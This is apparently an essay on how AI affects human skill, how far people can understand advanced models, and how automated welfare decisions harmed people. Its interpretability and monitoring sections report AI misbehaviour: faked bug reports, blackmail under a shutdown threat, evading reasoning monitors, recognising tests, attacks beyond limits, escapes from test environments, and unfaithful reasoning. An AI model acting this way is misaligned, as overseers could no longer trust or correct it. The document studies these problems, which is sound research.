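In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres used it only on certain dates, so doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the program was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in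 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. But they still found about six advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations.

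AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the records do not show, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first, as would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, likewise warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

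Budzyń and colleagues favour a different reading of the 25.3 per cent. They suspect that randomized trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided detection it had already lowered. If they are right, it matters how often a hospital uses the program. The trials they cite suggest that AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose it adds this to the lower rate of 22.4 per cent, and that the hospital uses it in a share $f$ of examinations. Detection returns to its old level when

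$$22.4 + 8.1f = 28.4,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.74$. A hospital that used AI in half its examinations would find fewer adenomas than before it bought the program, and one that used it in nine out of ten would find more. In the Polish centres AI added only 2.9 points, so by those figures even constant use would not make up the loss.

Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the program and were less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they used AI. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but their own study ended too soon to tell.

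Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline. They followed one centre for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before AI arrived kept improving in examinations without it. Doctors below that rate did better with AI but showed no significant change without it, so the program apparently helped them without teaching them much.

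This study was longer and larger than the Polish one, but it covered only one centre and did not assign patients at random. In both studies, doctors still did about half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, so neither shows what happens to doctors who always have it. Neither included beginners, who Bainbridge's argument suggests would be most at risk.

### Learning with the answer at hand

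Experiments can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in a clinic, though most have lasted minutes instead of months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 participants. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts, and some had OpenAI's model GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the model had been given the correct solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 questions, the researchers removed the AI and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

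| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after having AI | Solved by those who never had it | Skipped after having AI | Skipped by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a pretest to exclude people instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

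Part of the remaining gap may exist because people who copied answers missed out on practice. By the time the AI was removed, the others had worked through 11 problems themselves and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The extra skipping needs a different explanation, and Liu and colleagues offer two. People who get answers in seconds may come to find ordinary effort unreasonably slow, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation.

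How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent solved by the group without AI. This does not prove that hints are harmless, because people who ask only for hints may differ from other people in ways that three easy pretest questions did not reveal. People who turn down help probably differ in such ways too. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, far more than the group without access, although both had worked essentially alone.

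In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a task closer to paid work, asking 52 programmers to complete two exercises with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the ideas behind the library. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower and was not significantly faster. The 17 per cent seems to mean percentage points, because The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives average scores of around 50 per cent for the AI group and 65 per cent for the other.

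Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. They also watched recordings of everyone at work and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| How they used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
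| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then left all the code to the AI | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix one error after another | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 26 programmers chose their own patterns, and with so few people spread over six patterns, the averages could easily change in a larger study. Still, the two highest-scoring patterns took less than five minutes longer than handing over the whole task. More than half the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so general experience did not prevent people from learning less about something new.

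The best evidence that an AI tool's design affects learning comes from a Turkish high school, because the researchers decided who got which version. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025) had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot as well, or with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as those pupils, so the safeguards prevented most of the harm, but very little of the large gain in practice carried over to the exam.

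Easy access to AI help can contribute to the loss of skill. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, so asking may not have caused the whole difference.

Longer-term studies have to rely on records of what people do online. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly on average. This was not true of users who had also been on teams for two international contests that forbid AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests selects people who use AI to practise better instead of practising less. Banning AI in an exam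 may therefore show who has learned, even if the ban does not make anyone learn.

None of this establishes that people in general are losing skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. A school system could measure learning on a large scale by giving students the same test without AI every year and comparing classes that use AI in different ways.

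### Taking the machine's word for it

People can keep a skill but not use it when an AI system offers an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer without examining it. They tested this in three experiments, giving 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

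Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles it was set to get right and 31.5 per cent of those it was set to get wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

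In this paper's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer gave that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, they did so 73.2 per cent of the time. In 19.7 per cent of cases across the three, they rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1 per cent they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

Neither figure means that a wrong chatbot misled people three or four times out of five. Participants consulted it on only about half the puzzles, and its wrong answers were ones that many people would have given anyway. Without the chatbot, people in the first experiment got 54.2 per cent wrong. With a chatbot set to be wrong, they got 68.5 per cent wrong, an increase of 14.3 points. They consulted it on 52.8 per cent of these puzzles. If its presence made no difference when they ignored it, each consultation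 cost them a correct answer about

$$\frac{14.3}{52.8} \approx 27\%$$

of the time. That is still a serious effect, but about a third of what the 80 per cent figure suggests.

The same results imply that people using a chatbot that was right half the time would solve about 51 per cent of the puzzles on average, more than they solved alone. If they behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, the chatbot would need to be right only 36 per cent of the time to leave them better off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But people who defer without checking may not notice when the system stops being better than they are.

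In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Everyone in this group got both money and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

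The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered scores considerably. People given money and feedback solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles alone but only 45.5 per cent when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a drop of 18.7 points. Among the others, the drop was 11.7 points. Motivation made people better at the puzzles, so they had more right answers to lose. The experiments used trick questions and a rigged chatbot, and did not test whether anyone reasoned worse afterwards.

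### One and a half million conversations

In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations between consumers and the company's own Claude models. Two of the four had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's judgement or behaviour in one of these ways:

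- *Reality distortion*: the user comes to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms an unfounded suspicion that people are persecuting her. The potential was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user adopts judgements that do not reflect her own values, for example by letting Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person. It was severe in about 1 in 2,100.
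- *Action distortion*: the user acts against her own values, for example by sending a personal message that Claude wrote, word for word, when it does not say what she would want to say. It was severe in about 1 in 6,000.

In a sample of this size, these rates come to about 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations. Milder forms were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. When there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted judgement or acted on it, ratings fell below the usual level. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Training models to earn good ratings could therefore make this problem worse.

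The rates measure potential for harm. The researchers could see what people typed but not what they later believed or did. An AI model sorted the conversations. Anthropic was studying its own product, using data that outsiders cannot check. It had a commercial interest in low rates, although the study did report that the potential for distortion had grown over time. A single conversation also cannot show whether someone's judgement is declining, so researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test how they decide without Claude.

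### Calculators, navigation and the skills that matter

People have given up skills to machines before and mostly benefited. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and drivers who use satellite navigation may never learn the way. Shaw and Nave argue that chatbots are different, because someone with a calculator still decides what to calculate and what to do with the result, whereas someone who surrenders to a chatbot leaves the reasoning to it as well. But this difference depends more on the user than on the device, since a driver can follow a navigation system without thinking and a careful reader can check everything a chatbot tells her.

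Liu and colleagues have a better reply. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator can do them. Schools could restrict AI for the same reason they restrict calculators.

Losing a skill also matters less when the tool that replaces it is reliable and easy to replace. A calculator rarely gets a sum wrong. Most mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, and a rough estimate catches the serious ones. A new calculator costs a few dollars, so adults can safely forget long division if they can still estimate. An AI system that reads scans makes mistakes of its own, and the hospital may have no substitute for it.

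A lost skill matters if people need it to notice the system's errors, to carry on when the system fails, or to learn another skill needed for either. A doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma can't check the AI or take over from it, but forgetting how to type up her report would matter little. For programmers, Shen and Tamkin consider finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts important for supervising AI, and they expect remembering the exact way to write each command to matter less.

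Not everybody needs to keep every important skill, provided that hospitals between them keep enough radiologists who still practise reading scans unaided.

### Getting skill back and keeping it

None of these studies shows whether people can recover a lost skill. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after they had used AI and say they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Shen and Tamkin gave one quiz, straight after the task. The Polish centres kept using AI until the study ended. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework retained less, but that result does not show whether a week of practice would have let them catch up.

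Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI in every colonoscopy for a year and others to work without it, then having everyone work without it for three months. If the AI users' detection rate started low in those three months and then rose, they would have regained the skill they had lost. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Poland, the trial would need about 820 examinations in each group. It would need more to allow for differences between doctors, and more still to track the recovery week by week, but a few large hospitals could manage it.

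For now, there is better evidence for preventing the loss of skill than for reversing it. The strongest evidence comes from the school experiment, which assigned pupils at random and found that a tutor that withheld answers avoided most of the harm. The results for programmers who asked questions about the AI's code point the same way, but they could reflect differences between those who chose to ask and those who didn't. Liu and colleagues doubt that such designs will be enough, because people will always be tempted by an AI system that gives the answer at once. For example, a pupil who dislikes the tutor's hints can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

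Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. No simulator could prepare them for faults nobody had thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. The Polish study suggests that hands-on practice may not be enough. Those doctors did almost half their examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas, though AI may not have been the reason. If the problem is attention, regularly telling each doctor how many adenomas she finds without AI may help more than practice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback together with money helped people reject wrong answers.

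Practice and feedback cost money, and a hospital will find them harder to justify as its AI system improves. Yet Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If a system fails only once every ten years, its operators don't get the regular practice that monthly failures would give them, and they may face their first real failure with only their training to rely on.

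## How far people can understand advanced AI systems

A doctor who can no longer check an AI system's answers herself might still know which ones to doubt if she understands the system well enough. People use "understanding" to mean three different abilities, and how well anyone can understand an AI system in 2026 depends on which one they mean.

| What someone understands | What she could do with the scan-reading program | What she needs it for |
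|---|---|---|
| What the system will do | Estimate how many tumours it will miss among her patients | Deciding whether and where to use it |
| Why it gave one result | Name the features of this scan that led to the mark | Correcting or contesting that result |
| How it works inside | Trace the steps from the scan to the mark | Foreseeing failures that nobody has tested for, and finding aims that behaviour does not reveal |

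Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. Sailors used tables to predict tides long before Newton explained them. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, but they cannot forecast the weather on a particular day two months ahead. A hospital can know a program's error rate without knowing why it flagged a particular patient's lung. An engineer who traced every step of that decision might still wrongly predict what the program will decide for the next patient.

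### Finding a word inside a model

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at his company in July 2026, describes a method that recovers some of what happens inside a language model between a question and its answer.

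A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. The model converts the last layer's activation into a score for each token it could write next. People can read those scores, but the activations in the middle layers mean nothing to them. Gurnee and colleagues translate them with what they call the Jacobian lens:

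1. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in a middle layer's activation would change the activations in the last layer, for the same token and for later ones.
2. They average the results over 1,000 sample texts. This removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say particular words.
3. The averages form a grid of numbers, $J$. To read a new activation $h$, they multiply it by $J$ and then by $W$, the grid that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into scores. Leaving out some rescaling,

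$$\text{scores} = W J h.$$

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In one example, the researchers gave Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

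"Spider" might still have been a by-product that played no part in producing the answer. Each word has its own pattern of numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of that pattern. To test whether "spider" mattered, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant". If an activation contained five units of "spider" and one of "ant", for example, they would change it to one of "spider" and five of "ant", and leave everything else the same. The model then answered "6", the number of legs an ant has.

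The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions that needed an unspoken middle step. When they swapped that step, the matching new answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer did. This is evidence against the objection that the pattern for "spider" might contain some of the pattern for "8", so that the researchers had swapped the answer without meaning to. If they had, both swaps should work in the same layers.

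### How much of the model this explains

The patterns that the lens can read never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but they can explain a much larger share of its behaviour. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues used a different method to find the activity that represented the unspoken step, then split it into the part the lens could read and the rest. The readable part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in that activity, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of cases, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from acting through the readable part.

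Other behaviour hardly depends on these patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases, so seeing a word there does not prove that the model is using it. Removing the ten strongest patterns at each token reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero at the heaviest setting, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before.

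There is no single percentage for this method, but there is a rough one for an earlier method. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the steps inside an older model reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, and even their successes captured only part of the computation.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the patterns to thoughts that a person can describe, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts her posture. The comparison suggests how the lens could fail as a safety check. Gurnee and colleagues concede that a model's misbehaviour might be so well practised that it bypasses the patterns they can read. The lens is also limited to concepts that the model has a single token for. It works only on models that produce words, so it could not be applied as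 it stands to a program that turns a scan into a probability.

The lens can still reveal things that the model's text does not. In a test before the release of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a flaw in a piece of software, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before it had written anything about deception.

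### What a model writes about its reasons

Most advanced language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a doctor may be able to read an explanation of why a model suggested a diagnosis. Sometimes the model depends on this text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns their lens detects, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write down the steps than if it had to answer at once.

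But the text may leave out whatever determined the answer, because models can do some of the work without writing it down. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 immediately, while the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successive layers. A model that can calculate this way can also be influenced by something it never mentions.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning left out something that had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to that answer when it got the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent.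 Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A model can also easily use a hint without mentioning it, whereas a model that needs many written steps to plan something complicated has more trouble keeping the plan out of its reasoning.

Developers rely on that difficulty when they have other AI systems monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information.

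OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. That would limit the danger to tasks that need little written reasoning, but more tasks now fit that description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can manage without writing anything down may have grown about tenfold. If later models get harder to monitor at the same rate, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors would detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

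Astra uses a "looped" network, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a word. OpenAI is fairly sure that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The outside experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) mainly feared that competitors would extend the technique until people could not follow any of a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the industry to agree on a standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

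### Tests that the system recognises

Developers predict what a model will do mainly by testing it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation, once with Sol and once with Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, which is about once in 1,600 tasks for Astra. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the improvement over Sol may be smaller than the counts suggest.

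Any such forecast also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and switch on pollution controls that it mostly left off on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI.

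Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, tested Astra for only three days shortly before its release. The model's reasoning expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. The figure was 50.6 per cent when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

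The strength of a safety record depends on how many tests the model recognises. A run of 300 flawless tests rules out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, but only if the model behaves in all of them as it would in real use. If it recognises half of them and behaves well for that reason, only the other 150 count, and the limit rises to 2 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent, only 15 count, and the limit is about 20 per cent. Testers can count only the tests that the model explicitly identifies as tests, so they do not know which limit applies.

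Interpretability can help researchers remove a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged situation in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

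The model's recognition that it was being tested had therefore hidden a tendency to blackmail, which is why the ordinary result was 0 in 180. Other things also restrained the model, since it still declined in 93 per cent of the altered runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Removing so many patterns may also have impaired the model in other ways, so 13 in 180 is not an estimate of how often the unaltered model would resort to blackmail in a real company.

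Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. In simulated hacking exercises run by AISI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the laboratory. AISI did not find this very reassuring, because other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their limits.

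### Whether explanation can catch up

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, warned in the journal Science of a "narrowing window to understand AI". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they see three trends behind it: AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, people's understanding of AI is shrinking, and AI systems understand people increasingly well, including their fears, uncertainty and need to belong.

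The first trend could leave no engineer who remembers why a system was designed the way it was, though human researchers were still in control in the work METR examined at Anthropic. The second is true only in a relative sense, because researchers know more about the inside of a language model than they did in 2024, but there is also more to know, and each new design can make old methods less useful. The third makes the other two more serious, because a system that models its readers well could write explanations that convince them whether or not the explanations are true.

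Some researchers expect understanding to catch up. The statistician Bryon Aragam, quoted by SUFE, argues that engineers can build a network as big and deep as they like and still have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". That would spare researchers the work of decoding a finished model, but companies would have to adopt such designs, and Astra suggests that they may choose efficiency instead. In the essay where he admitted how little developers understood, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027 by looking inside them. The lens is progress towards that goal, but its discoverers report that swaps fail in at least 30 per cent of trials and that it misses some kinds of behaviour entirely, which leaves much to do in a year.

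People may not have to do all this work themselves. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to interpret their tracing method's output for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is far too slow for a model that answers millions of questions a day. An AI system could do it faster, and Gurnee and colleagues have already tested their lens in an auditing system run by AI agents. If AI helps people build new models faster, it could also help them study those models faster.

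An AI system's explanation is itself the output of an opaque system and may be plausible but wrong. Another AI system that checks it may make the same mistakes, as happened in Kim and colleagues' study when a model marked other models' answers.

A better check is to use the explanation to make a prediction. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 then predicted each unit's activity from the description alone, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Current systems might do far better. People can run this comparison without trusting the explainer, just as they can see that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6 without knowing how the lens found "spider".

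Checking an AI system's reasoning by hand works well for short claims. If a system explained a decision in 10,000 steps and ten of them were wrong, a person who checked 100 at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one error. Researchers could check far more steps by machine, provided the checking program is simple enough for people to understand.

People who want to understand a model also need access to it. Outsiders can repeat some of this work on models whose weights are public, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example. Anthropic invited independent experts to comment on the work on its own models and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but commenting on an experiment is not the same as repeating it. The experts included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene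 and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired much of the work. Holz's Science article *Who checks what AI can do?* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that research models broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. A hospital that buys a model from one of these companies has to accept the seller's account of how it works, unless the seller lets someone else examine the model's internals.

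## What automated decisions have done to the people judged

A hospital that distrusts a seller's account of an AI system can buy a different one, but a welfare claimant judged by a computer cannot take her claim to another office and may not know that a computer was involved. She needs *contestability*, the practical ability to learn the grounds for a decision that affects her, challenge it and have it changed. Cases in Australia and the Netherlands show what can happen to people who lack it.

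### How Robodebt invented debts

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of what went wrong.

By law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The welfare department had the income people reported, and the tax office had the pay their employers reported, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. If the two figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight of that period.

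A student might live on benefits from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then earn A$26,000 in a job from January to June. If her employer reports the money against the whole year, averaging spreads it over 26 fortnights and credits her with A$1,000 in each. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

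| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Her income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | None |
| Benefit due on her actual income | A$550 | None |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | A$125 | She made no claim |

The system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all. A 10 per cent penalty brings this to A$6,077.50. But she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

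If the employer had given the exact dates, averaging would have produced A$2,000 for each working fortnight and no debt. But exact dates would not have helped a waiter whose shifts changed every week. Averaging also worked badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

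Anyone could do this calculation on paper. People could not understand their debts because the department's notices did not explain the sum. This was secrecy, one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, and a paragraph of plain English would have removed it.

### Why people could not clear their names

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Staff picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months.

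Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was their correct income for the year. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. Others had moved house and never saw a letter. In 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

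Suppose such a system wrongly charges 1,000 people, 400 of them respond, and half of those can find their payslips. Then 200 prove their case. If a better letter enabled all 400 to do so, 600 people would still have false debts. Requiring an official to get fortnightly records from the employer before claiming any money could protect all 1,000, including those who would not respond to a letter.

Lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Early in 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

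Some people appealed and won. Members of the administrative tribunal cancelled their debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to settle a case in the Federal Court.

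The Australian government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people affected by its automated Robodebt scheme, which royal commissioner Catherine Holmes called "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, bringing total redress, including cancelled debts, to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The same article links the scheme to several suicides.

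### A risk score for Dutch parents

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a model that learned from data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities used it to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. As a result, non-Dutch applicants received higher risk scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

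An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but could not see why a score was high. Amnesty International considered this a central failure of the system. If the official had known that a score was high because of two contradictory addresses, she could have checked them. With only a number, she had to search the whole file for something wrong, and could not tell whether the applicant's nationality had raised the score.

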